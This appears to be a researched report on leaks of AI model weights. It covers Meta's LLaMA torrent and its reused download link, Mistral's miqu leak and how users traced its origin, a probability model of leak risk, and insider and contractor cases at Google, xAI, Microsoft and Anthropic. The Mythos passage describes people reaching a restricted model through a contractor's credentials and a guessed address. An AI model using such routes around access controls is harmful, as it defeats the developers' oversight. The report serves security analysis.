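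Meta announced LLaMA on Friday 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. The licence allowed research but not commercial use. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would decide case by case on applications from academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. They had good reason to apply, because outsiders could use OpenAI's GPT-3 only as a hosted service, and LLaMA beat it on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *Runaway LLaMA*.

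Applicants filled in a Google form. Meta emailed those it approved a signed URL, a web address containing a code that the server checks before it sends the file. The instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril, Izacard and colleagues, 2023), were to paste this address into a short download script and run it. Meta has not published how many people it approved.

### The torrent and the pull request

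The torrent appeared on 4chan a week after the announcement. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to Thursday at about 9:45 pm Indian time and gives the poster's pseudonym as "llamanon". It was still Thursday in Europe and America then, so time zones probably do not explain the difference. The magazine also lists only the smallest and largest models, although the torrent in circulation on 4 March had all four. It may be describing an earlier upload, which would explain both discrepancies, or it may have got the details wrong.

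Someone then opened a pull request on Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA to add the torrent link next to the application form. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, which outsiders can submit and the owner can accept or refuse. This one was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". A second pull request offered another set of weights.

On 7 March a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that the first pull request had been up for days, and asked whether the leak was a publicity stunt. The delay is weak evidence for a stunt, because GitHub displays pull requests without the owner's approval and the link had already spread across the internet. Still, Meta could have closed the request and hidden its contents in minutes.

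### The download link inside the torrent

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts code as shawwn, started downloading the torrent, which would take more than 16 hours. He found a working link to Meta's server in the files that had already arrived. The leaker had evidently followed Meta's instructions and pasted their personal link into the download script, then included the script in the torrent with the weights.

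Presser published his own script, *llama-dl*, that let anyone use the link. Meta disabled the link about two hours later. According to his running notes, this happened at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, apparently on 4 or 5 March, and a replacement was available at 3:58 a.m. He had copied all the files to R2, a storage service run by Cloudflare.

He chose R2 because it does not charge for outgoing data. Most storage companies do, which normally discourages people from hosting large models for strangers. At five cents per gigabyte, for example, sending out the full LLaMA package a thousand times would cost about $12,000. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement within a day or two, and he assumed that thousands had downloaded the models, though he had no count.

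The link is good evidence that the torrent was genuine. Presser used it to download the files from Meta's server, then pointed his torrent software at the folder. The software compares each piece of a file with a fingerprint stored in the torrent and fetches any piece that does not match. It began sharing immediately, without fetching any pieces, so the leaked files were identical to the ones Meta was sending out.

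It also shows that the leaker had access to a link that Meta had issued to someone. Presser thought that the recipient was an outside applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could find the name by searching its list of issued links. Analytics India Magazine reported, without giving a source, that Meta had included the code specifically to catch leakers. But signed URLs are a common way to limit who can download a file, whether or not the owner plans to trace anyone.

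But the link does not prove that the approved applicant posted the torrent. The applicant may have forwarded the email to a friend or left the folder on a shared university server. If an intruder took the link from the applicant's mailbox, the case would count as weight theft, though nobody has published evidence of that. The applicant may also have used a false name, in which case Meta's records would lead only to an email address. An employee might have obtained a link too, but would have had easier ways to copy the files. The most likely explanation is that an approved applicant leaked the files or gave them to someone who did.

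Meta presumably knows whose link it was, but neither Meta nor the press has publicly named anyone, so the leaker is publicly known only as llamanon.

### How long 235 gigabytes took to copy

The four models came to 235,164,838,073 bytes, of which the largest accounted for more than half. Dividing the total by the speeds that Presser reported in the early and final versions of *llama-dl* gives these times:

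| Where the files came from | Speed (megabytes per second) | Time for all four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The torrent, on 4 March | 11 | about 6 hours |
| Presser's copy on R2 | 40 | 98 minutes |
| Meta's server, average | 120 | 33 minutes |
| Meta's server, peak | 220 | 18 minutes |

Presser timed one complete download from Meta at 19 minutes and 21 seconds, or about 200 megabytes per second. His first estimate of 16 hours for the torrent implies 4 megabytes per second. He later measured 11 megabytes per second, when more people were probably supplying the files.

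These speeds require a very fast connection. Over a home line of 100 megabits per second, the whole package takes more than five hours to download from any source, so the torrent was nearly as fast as Meta's server for most people at home. Many did not need the whole package, and the smallest model, at 13.5 gigabytes, took about 20 minutes to download even by torrent.

Meta responded to Presser's script in two hours. That was quick by ordinary standards, but long enough for a user with a good connection to download everything three times. The response did not affect the torrent, which had already been up for at least a day.

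### Running LLaMA and building on it

Meta's code split the 65-billion-weight model across eight data-centre graphics processors. At 16 bits per weight, the model took up about 131 gigabytes, too much for any single graphics processor of the time. By the morning of 5 March, a user of the forum Hacker News had quantised it to 8 bits, which halved its size, and was running it on a single Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, rented for $1.50 an hour. That weekend, others ran the smallest model on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. One person ran it on a desktop computer's main processor at several words a second.

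At first many people thought the model was bad. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. The "temperature" setting controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Presser concluded that Meta's default temperature was too high and that the software lacked a penalty for repetition, so the output rambled or repeated itself. He changed both, shared the result by 7 March, and now thought LLaMA came close to GPT-3. Two days earlier he had doubted this because one of the smaller models seemed unable to identify Captain Picard.

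Three better-known projects followed within the month:

- **llama.cpp, 10 March.** The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that runs LLaMA on ordinary laptops and desktops, mainly by quantising it to 4 bits. The 13-billion-weight model then takes up about 8 gigabytes instead of 26. The software developer Simon Willison soon had that size running on a MacBook.
- **Alpaca, 13 March.** Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model, for a few hundred dollars.
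- **Vicuna, 30 March.** A group drawn mostly from US universities fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model on about 70,000 conversations that users of ChatGPT had shared online.

Alpaca came out a week after Presser told The Verge that a ChatGPT-like version of LLaMA would probably take up to two years. He had expected someone to repeat OpenAI's training method for ChatGPT, but the Stanford team found a cheaper one.

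Alpaca did not need the leak. Meta had given Stanford the weights under the research licence, VentureBeat reported, and the team held back its fine-tuned version while it discussed the matter with Meta. Vicuna's developers could also have qualified for access, and no public evidence shows that they used a leaked copy. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the difference between their weights and the original ones. Users had to add this to a copy of LLaMA to get a working model, and people without Meta's approval could get that copy from the torrent.

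The same is true of llama.cpp, which contains code but no weights. Justine (2023), a programmer who made it load models faster, told new users on 5 April to request access from Meta. Gerganov could have written the software with an approved copy, but far fewer people could have used it without the leak. Even BasedGPT, a chatbot that users prompted into hate speech, was not clearly a result of the leak, because its maker said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately.

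### Meta's statement and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). This could refer to people who lied on the form, people who used the torrent, or both. Meta also told reporters that it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023). Meanwhile, it sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said that the attempt to restrict the model had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

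On 6 June the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protected it. They also accused the company of failing to meaningfully assess that risk.

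The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but they worried mainly about misuse. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while LLaMA complied. This comparison is weak evidence about Meta's security, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and Meta had released LLaMA as a raw text predictor for researchers. The letter also cites Stanford's Alpaca, whose public demo the university had withdrawn, as an example of what could go wrong. But Stanford had its copy of LLaMA with Meta's permission, so better security would not have prevented Alpaca.

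Their questions about the release itself were more useful. They asked:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, and how it had vetted them;
- what technical safeguards it had used against onward copying;
- whether it had considered a hosted service, or a restricted environment on its own computers, instead of handing out the files;
- what it had done since to track the copies, and whether it had changed its policy.

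They gave Meta until 15 June. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told employees that week that he remained committed to open research. Meta does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered in private. The answers to the first two questions would show whether LLaMA leaked because Meta had approved too many people or because it had checked them badly.

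### Did the leak lead to Llama 2's commercial licence?

Meta published the next version, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023 for "research and commercial use" (quoted in Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). The main restriction applied to companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which mostly meant Meta's largest competitors. In less than five months, Meta went from requiring an application and banning commercial use to offering a licence that nearly any business could accept.

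Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*, wrote that Meta gave up and "embraced the release" because it could not get the leaked copies taken down. That may be why Meta stopped pursuing copies of the first LLaMA, but it is a poor explanation for the release of Llama 2. Nobody outside Meta had leaked the new model, and Meta was free to keep it private.

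Goldman's account is more convincing because it draws on people who took part in the decision. LeCun told her the demand for the leaked model had surprised Meta's leaders. Developers and companies wrote to him, to Zuckerberg and to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open it up. The three men and others then argued about it in weekly calls. Opponents asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what would happen if someone used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg heard all sides and decided in favour of opening the model.

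This suggests that the leak could have mattered by increasing commercial interest in LLaMA. Only researchers could apply for access, so a law firm or a hospital company could not have tried the model legally. After the leak, such companies could see what it did but still had no right to build a business on it, which gave them a reason to ask Meta for a better licence. Without the leak, the release would still have produced research like Alpaca, but probably much less commercial interest.

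There is also good evidence that Meta was already leaning this way. LeCun had made open publication a condition of joining the company in 2013, or close to it, and Galactica had been open. The restrictions on LLaMA were the exception, and Meta had adopted them because of one bad experience. On the day of the announcement, Zuckerberg said Meta was committed to open research (Wagner and Bass, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering*). The developers had used only public training data, which they noted made the work "compatible with open-sourcing". Llama 2's training began in January 2023, according to Meta's documentation, so the company was working on a successor before the leak.

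But none of these earlier statements promised a commercial licence. Sharing a model with researchers costs a company little, whereas letting other businesses use it for free means giving up possible revenue. The first public sign that Meta might offer such a licence came on 26 April, almost eight weeks after the leak. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to make later work "even more open" than LLaMA, and would have to "figure out a way to do that", according to The Stack (2023).

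Zuckerberg gave business reasons that day. In the call transcribed by Rev (2023), he said Meta has less need than Google, Microsoft or Amazon to keep its infrastructure private because it does not sell cloud computing. If other companies adopted Meta's tools, they would improve them and could lower Meta's costs, as Meta had already seen with Open Compute, its published designs for data-centre hardware. These incentives existed before March 2023 and would have favoured an open Llama 2 even without the leak. But by the time he spoke, outside developers had been improving LLaMA for free for weeks, so the leak may have added to his confidence in the argument.

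By mid-June, after the senators' letter, the technology news site The Information reported that the next version would be available for commercial use, so the political pressure evidently had not stopped the plan. The leak helped the case for openness because developers responded enthusiastically and influential people inside Meta already wanted to publish. It could easily have had the opposite effect, since the uproar over Galactica had made Meta more cautious only months before.

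The leak therefore probably made the commercial licence come sooner, and may have decided a close argument, but saying it caused the licence would be too strong. Much of the evidence for its influence is LeCun's recollection 16 months later, and he had wanted an open release all along. Meta has not published records of the weekly calls or disclosed when someone first proposed a commercial licence for Llama 2. If that was before 3 March, the case for the leak's influence would be considerably weaker.

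## The Mistral leak, January 2024: a copy passed on from a customer

On 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unfamiliar language model to Hugging Face. Three days later Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral had chosen its early customers itself, whereas Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers it hardly knew. Mistral's model still leaked about four months after the company finished training it.

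### Why customers had copies

Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023 and published its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September. It then had four clients and planned to sell some models and give others away, according to *The economics of trading equity for compute are not great* (Smith, 2023). In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published the same day as the model, Mistral promised paying customers both the weights and the source code of its proprietary models, to run on their own machines or in a private part of a cloud. Customers could then keep their data in-house, control their costs and adjust the model's guardrails and tone. Mensch later said in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn* that a customer's technical team could modify the licensed weights "at will".

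Giving customers a copy of the model was also the quickest way to get them started. Mistral did not open its hosted service to the public until 11 December 2023, and then only in beta, so a company that wanted to try a large Mistral model that autumn had few other options.

Mistral also saved time by further training the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 instead of training a model from scratch. Smith reports that training Mistral 7B took about 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time. A model with ten times as many weights needs roughly ten times as much for the same amount of text. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, Mensch wrote that the aim was "to quickly start working with a few selected customers" and that the training finished on the day Mistral 7B came out. Meta had published Llama 2 on 18 July, so the further training took about ten weeks at most.

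### From upload to confirmation

Miqu Dev's page had three files under the name "miqu-1-70b" and little information except a note that the model used Mistral's prompt format. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link that day. People were testing the model by 29 January, and on 30 January one of them said on X that it had beaten every language model except GPT-4 on one test.

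Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, because an unexplained upload resembled the way it had released a model before. In December it had released its open model Mixtral as a torrent, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

On 31 January Mensch blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the leaked copy as quantised and watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark that could show where it came from. He did not say whether Mistral had used the mark to identify the customer or the customer had admitted the leak. He also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that several customers had it. No one outside the companies has publicly confirmed his account of who leaked the file.

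### How outsiders had guessed the origin

The first clue was that the model used Mistral's prompt format. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's, and these markers differ between developers. This was weak evidence, because anyone can fine-tune a model to use Mistral's markers. The name was another clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

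Users on Hugging Face debated several explanations. One had heard that the model was a merge of other models. Another thought it was a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, until someone pointed out that the file had no router. The same user observed that the model mimicked Mistral's style "very closely" and suggested that someone had fine-tuned it on answers from Mistral Medium, the best model in Mistral's hosted service. This was a serious alternative, and it would have meant the model was distilled rather than leaked. Someone also guessed that Mistral had trained the model on the Llama architecture, perhaps for a quick presentation to investors, which was close to Mensch's later account.

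The files contained better evidence. In *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* on Hugging Face, the user Nexesenex examined a setting called theta, which affects how a model represents the positions of words. Llama 2 models normally have a theta of 10,000, but miqu's was 1,000,000. The only Llama 2 descendants Nexesenex knew of with that value were Meta's CodeLlama models, which specialise in programming.

Meta released a CodeLlama with 70 billion weights at about the same time, so Nexesenex compared the two by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text (lower is better). On passages of 512 tokens, miqu scored 4.3 and CodeLlama 6.5. On passages of 6,144 tokens, miqu improved to 3.7, while CodeLlama failed, scoring 154. Nexesenex used 2-bit files of both models and tested them on the same text, so the results ruled out miqu being a renamed CodeLlama. Nexesenex also found miqu unusually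 good at French, which is weak evidence that it came from a Paris company.

A year later a more rigorous test confirmed part of Mensch's account. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of models to see whether they shared an origin. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, and their order depends on the random weights from which training started. If two models started separately, the tenth unit in a layer of one has no special resemblance to the tenth unit in the other. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs fall in the same order. Even extensive fine-tuning leaves the order largely intact. Zhu and colleagues found that miqu descends from Llama 2's 70-billion-weight model. Their result does not show who retrained or leaked it.

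### The benchmark scores

People quoted miqu's scores as evidence of its quality and its origin. The second, third and fourth rows below come from posts on X that TechBriefly (2024) and the software company Second State preserve. The other rows come from the users' own pages on Hugging Face.

| Date | Test | Result | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January 2024 | HellaSwag: choose the sensible continuation of a passage | 86.5% (2-bit file) | Nexesenex |
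| 30 January | EQ-Bench: judge how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions | 83.5 (4-bit file) | N8 Programs |
| 31 January | MT-Bench: answer a question and a follow-up | Just behind Mistral Medium | anton |
| 31 January | HumanEval: write short programs | About 61% | anton |
| 30 January or later | MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 74.0% (converted 16-bit file) | 152334H |

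The EQ-Bench score attracted the most attention, because N8 Programs wrote that miqu had beaten Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. N8 Programs added that EQ-Bench scores correlate at 0.97 with MMLU scores, but a correlation across many models of very different ability does not show which of two nearly equal models is better. A user in Hugging Face's *Is the difference really significant?* pointed out that EQ-Bench results vary by an average of 2.93% between runs of the same model, which is more than two points at miqu's level. A separate run gave miqu 82.9. Miqu scored slightly below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench and slightly above it on EQ-Bench, so the two were probably about equally good.

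Comparisons between different testers were even less reliable. Nexesenex measured only 47% on MMLU for a 2-bit file, against 152334H's 74%. The 2-bit file was a cruder copy, but a 3-bit one reached only 50%, so most of the gap probably came from differences in how the two testers' programs presented and scored the questions. Comparing either figure with another model's score from the other program would have been misleading.

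Some tests were too small to mean much. TechBriefly reported that miqu answered 17 of 18 questions correctly on German data-protection exams, while Mixtral answered all 18 correctly. Second State asked how many apples a person has today if they have five today and ate three last week. Miqu answered correctly, but Mistral 7B did not. Opinions also varied widely. Nexesenex called miqu probably the best model of its size and found "little censorship", but a commenter in Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* thought it was mediocre and far too quick to refuse requests.

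Second State wrote that many people took Mensch's post as confirmation that miqu was Mistral Medium. Mensch had not said it was. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) had described Medium as a "prototype model", and miqu may have been an earlier version of it. Similar scores are consistent with this but cannot prove it, because unrelated models often score alike.

### Turning the quantised files back into 16-bit ones

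The *miqu-1-70b* upload, listed under miqudev, contained files of 48.8, 41.4 and 25.5 gigabytes. The model has about 69 billion weights, so the files use roughly 5.7, 4.8 and 3 bits per weight. A 16-bit version would take up about 138 gigabytes, and nobody has published one that came from Mistral.

Many people wanted a 16-bit file anyway. The leaked files were in the format of llama.cpp, the program for running models on ordinary computers, but most tools for fine-tuning and merging expected the format of PyTorch, the standard software for training. So the user 152334H converted the largest file. *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) dates the result to 30 January, a day before Mensch's statement. 152334H explained to alpindale in *Conversion to pytorch* that llama.cpp first expanded the numbers to 16 bits, and a script then rearranged them into PyTorch's layout. The script worked for miqu because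 the model had exactly the same shape as Llama 2's largest version, the only shape the script supported.

The conversion could not undo the rounding. In simplified form, where *w* is the original weight, *s* the scaling factor of its block and *q* the whole number that the file stores:

*q* = round(*w* / *s*)

*w*(converted) = *s* × *q*

Suppose that *s* is 0.02 and the original weight was 0.137. Dividing the weight by *s* gives 6.85, which rounds to 7, and multiplying 7 by *s* gives a converted weight of 0.14. A 16-bit file can store 0.137, but that value can't be recovered from the quantised file because 0.133 and 0.145 also become 0.14. One user compared the result to a scan of a blurry photograph, which is no sharper than the original but can now be edited in Photoshop.

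152334H checked the conversion by asking both versions for "eloquent high camp prose about a cute catgirl". The answers matched for the first 22 words and then diverged. Tiny differences in the arithmetic can change one word, and every later word depends on it.

The converted file became the usual starting point for new models. Hugging Face's *added NOMERGE license* lists 25 fine-tuned models and 50 merges built on it. 152334H had attached a licence that banned merging, although the leaked weights were Mistral's, and few people seem to have taken it seriously. One user stacked overlapping sections of the model to make a version with 103 billion weights. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* credits Mistral with the original and recommends the company's "newer, better, official models".

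It is less clear whether the leaker ever had a better copy. Nexesenex, in *An interesting yet useless consideration over the fp16 being out or not*, noticed that the smallest file used a version of the 2-bit format that llama.cpp had introduced only that month. The customer had probably received its copy earlier, so someone must have made this file later, from either one of the larger quantised files or a 16-bit original. All three files carried the same internal label, "D:\HF", apparently a folder on a Windows computer, but llama.cpp copies such labels when it quantises a file again, so the label does not show which source was used. A user proposed converting the largest file to 2 bits and checking whether the result matched the smallest one exactly, but nobody in the discussion reported doing it. Mensch's wording suggests that Mistral supplied only a quantised copy.

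If so, this precaution kept the exact weights private but did little to protect the model's abilities. The 4-bit file performed about as well as the best model Mistral was selling, and it ran on 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, the amount in two high-end gaming cards.

### "Might consider attribution"

Mensch opened a pull request on Miqu Dev's page, proposing an edit to the model's description. He titled it "Might consider attribution" and left the explanation blank. Mistral did not publicly demand that anyone remove the files. One user replied that it was "the funniest pull request of all time", and another asked Mensch to release the full model "now that the cat is out of the bag" (Hugging Face, *Might consider attribution*).

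One commenter called miqu a stolen model and argued that Mistral might have had good reason to withhold it, since an early-access version could have serious undiscovered faults. In Hugging Face's *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked the site to take the model down out of respect for what Mistral had given to the open-source community. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Hugging Face still listed all three files about ten months later.

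Mistral has not explained why its response was so mild. Mensch stressed that the model was old, and Mistral did release a newer one, Mistral Large, on 26 February, as a hosted service only. The leaked model's age made the loss less serious but not trivial, because miqu was only four months old and about as good as a model Mistral was charging for at the time.

Mistral's reputation probably mattered more. The company had won developers' goodwill by releasing Mistral 7B and Mixtral under licences that let anyone use them, and many of the people downloading miqu admired it. One of them told Mensch that he did not want "another 'Open'AI situation". Legal action against such people would have damaged that goodwill and achieved little, since they already had the files and were promising to spread them. It could still have made miqu harder for casual users to find, as Meta had tried to do with LLaMA,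 so Mistral's inability to recall every copy is only part of the explanation.

Mistral had another reason to avoid a dispute, because the leaked model was built on Llama 2. Meta's licence allowed companies to build on its model, but Mistral would have had to argue over which part of the weights was its own work. Embarrassment is a less likely motive, because Mensch volunteered the connection to Llama 2 in his first statement. The leak also brought free publicity. Mensch ended that statement with "stay tuned!", which VentureBeat took as a hint that Mistral might soon match GPT-4. Willison (2024) noted in *Monday, 26th February 2024* that Mistral Large fell slightly short of GPT-4 on benchmarks.

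### The customer and its employee

Mistral named neither the customer nor the employee, and neither is known to have faced a lawsuit, a cancelled contract or a dismissal, though they may have faced private consequences. Nobody has alleged a break-in, and Mensch's description suggests that the employee had ordinary access to the file at work, which would make this a leak but not weight theft.

People who built on miqu noticed the lack of enforcement. In *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF* on Hugging Face, the maker of Midnight Miqu, a popular merge, told users that "Mistral has been cool about it so far". The maker also warned that the model was suitable only for personal use and that users downloaded it at their own legal risk.

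Mistral continued to let customers run its closed models themselves. In May 2025, according to Willison (2025, *7th May 2025*), it offered Mistral Medium 3 for use on customers' own machines with four or more graphics processors, but did not publish the weights. It later published the weights of a successor, Medium 3.5, on its Hugging Face page.

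## Partners, contractors, employees and hosts as routes out

Mistral had given the leaked model to a customer, and Meta had sent LLaMA to applicants it approved. In both cases, and in most of the leaks described so far, no outsider seems to have broken into the developer's systems.

| Leak | Who held the copy that escaped | Did the leaker have legitimate access? | Did anyone break a technical control? |
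| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | An approved applicant, most likely | Probably | No sign of it |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | The developer | No | Yes, by an unknown method |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | An approved applicant | Probably | No sign of it |
| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Unknown, perhaps an approved applicant or a hosting partner | Probably | No sign of it |
| Mistral's miqu, January 2024 | An early-access customer | Yes, according to Mistral | No sign of it |
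| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown; one newsletter blamed an accidental exposure on Hugging Face | Unclear | No, if the newsletter was right |

WizardLM 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are not in the table because an organisation that had helped to make each model published it openly.

Four of these six leaks probably came from an applicant, customer or partner. Better protection of the developer's servers would not have prevented those four, because the developer had deliberately sent the file out. Meta's signed links kept out people who had no link, but they could not control what a recipient did with the file after downloading it.

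### How the risk grows with the number of holders

If each holder of a model independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance that ten holders all keep it safe is 0.995^10, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of at least one leak. With 100 holders the chance of a leak is 39%, and with 500 it is about 92%. The 0.5% is invented, but for any small chance, the risk at first grows almost in proportion to the number of holders, then levels off close to certainty.

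The number of holders is easy to underestimate because it should include everyone who can copy the file. Mistral's leaker was one employee of a customer. If ten customers each let 50 employees read the file, 500 people could leak it. The risk also grows with time. If each holder has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file per year, ten holders who keep it for five years have a 22% chance of at least one leak.

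Some holders are also more careful than others. If their individual chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

*P*(leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose that nine holders each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights and the tenth, whose servers are badly run, has a 5% chance. The chance of a leak is then 9.2%, almost double the chance with ten careful holders. Dropping the careless holder reduces it to 4.4%, while dropping a careful one only reduces it to 8.7%. A developer with a short list of customers therefore gains most by finding the least secure one.

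The holders' risks may also be linked. If all ten store the file with the same cloud company, one break-in there could expose every copy. If that break-in has a 2% chance of happening, on top of each holder's own 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one leak rises from 4.9% to 6.8%. Cutting the ten holders to one would still leave a 2.5% chance, because the remaining copy would be with the same cloud company.

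However, a link between holders does not always make a leak more likely. If each holder's 0.5% chance of a leak comes entirely from the cloud company they share, either all ten copies leak or none do, so the chance of any leak is only 0.5%. This is much better for the model's developer than ten separate 0.5% chances, since one leaked copy is enough to spread the model. The danger is greater for the cloud company's customers as a group, who could all lose different models on the same day.

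### Employees at Google and xAI

Larger developers have had security failures through the same kinds of people and companies, though no weights are known to have leaked in the cases below.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

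The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The department did not list weights among the stolen secrets. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out those for espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Miller (2026) reported a sentence of one year less a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

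The case is good evidence that a trusted employee could move documents out of a leading AI developer for about a year, but weaker evidence that one could do the same with weights. The text of 2,000 pages fits in a few megabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, and far fewer employees may have had access to Google's weights than to its engineering documents.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found a suspected theft much sooner. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, the company alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, after renaming and compressing them. Li resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. It also says that Li admitted taking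 the files in a handwritten statement. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

*OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (Courthouse News Service, 2026) describes an allegation that the files included xAI's entire source code base. xAI named model weights among its trade secrets but did not allege that Li took any. It was asking a court to act urgently, so it had a strong reason to mention the weights if it knew they had been taken. But it was still investigating, and it may not have wanted to describe its losses precisely in public.

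The Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes Judge Rita Lin as writing in February 2026 that Li and another engineer had transferred source code to their personal devices. Lin was deciding whether xAI's separate suit against OpenAI could go ahead. At that stage judges generally assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so her statement was not a finding against either engineer. She dismissed that suit for good in June.

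xAI's logs gave it a suspect within 17 days, but that would have been far too late to stop someone from copying a model, which can take only hours.

Developers now put considerable effort into watching their own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs and that Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building closed to other employees. Anthropic also warned investors that people using false identities had applied to work there. If one of them got a job with access to weights and copied a model, the logs would record an authorised employee opening a file, and the company might mistake the theft for an ordinary insider leak.

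### Microsoft's storage link

Employees can also expose files by accident. Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models with a link for downloading them from Azure, the company's cloud service. In June 2023 the security company Wiz found that the link opened the researchers' whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. The files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link had been public since 2020. Microsoft disabled it two days after Wiz reported it, and later said the mistake had exposed no customer data.

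The link contained a signed code that set which files visitors could open, what they could do with them and when the link expired. Whoever made it had chosen the entire account instead of one folder, and the link also let visitors change and delete files. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have put malicious code into the models that outsiders were downloading. Azure kept no central list of such links, so administrators had no easy way to find one that gave too much access.

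Wiz did not report finding any unreleased weights, but the link would have exposed any that the researchers had kept in the account. Its 38 terabytes would be enough space for 19 models of two terabytes each. Unlike Ding or the person who leaked miqu, the employee responsible could have leaked weights without intending to.

### The contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a small group on a private Discord channel began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI, and worked out where the model was. The Next Web's *Unauthorized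 users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed its web address on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment.

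Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. If the contractor had needed its own copy of the model for its tests, the same lapse could have given the group permanent access.

The case also shows how hosted access can fail. The contractor's employee was allowed to use some of Anthropic's systems, and the main obstacle to reaching this one seems to have been its address, which the group could guess. A secret address is weak protection because the server does not check whether the person who finds it has permission. The group reportedly needed information from two companies, so the breach at Mercor made a lapse at the contractor more dangerous. A developer that assesses each partner separately can easily miss such a link.

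### Hugging Face as a shared host

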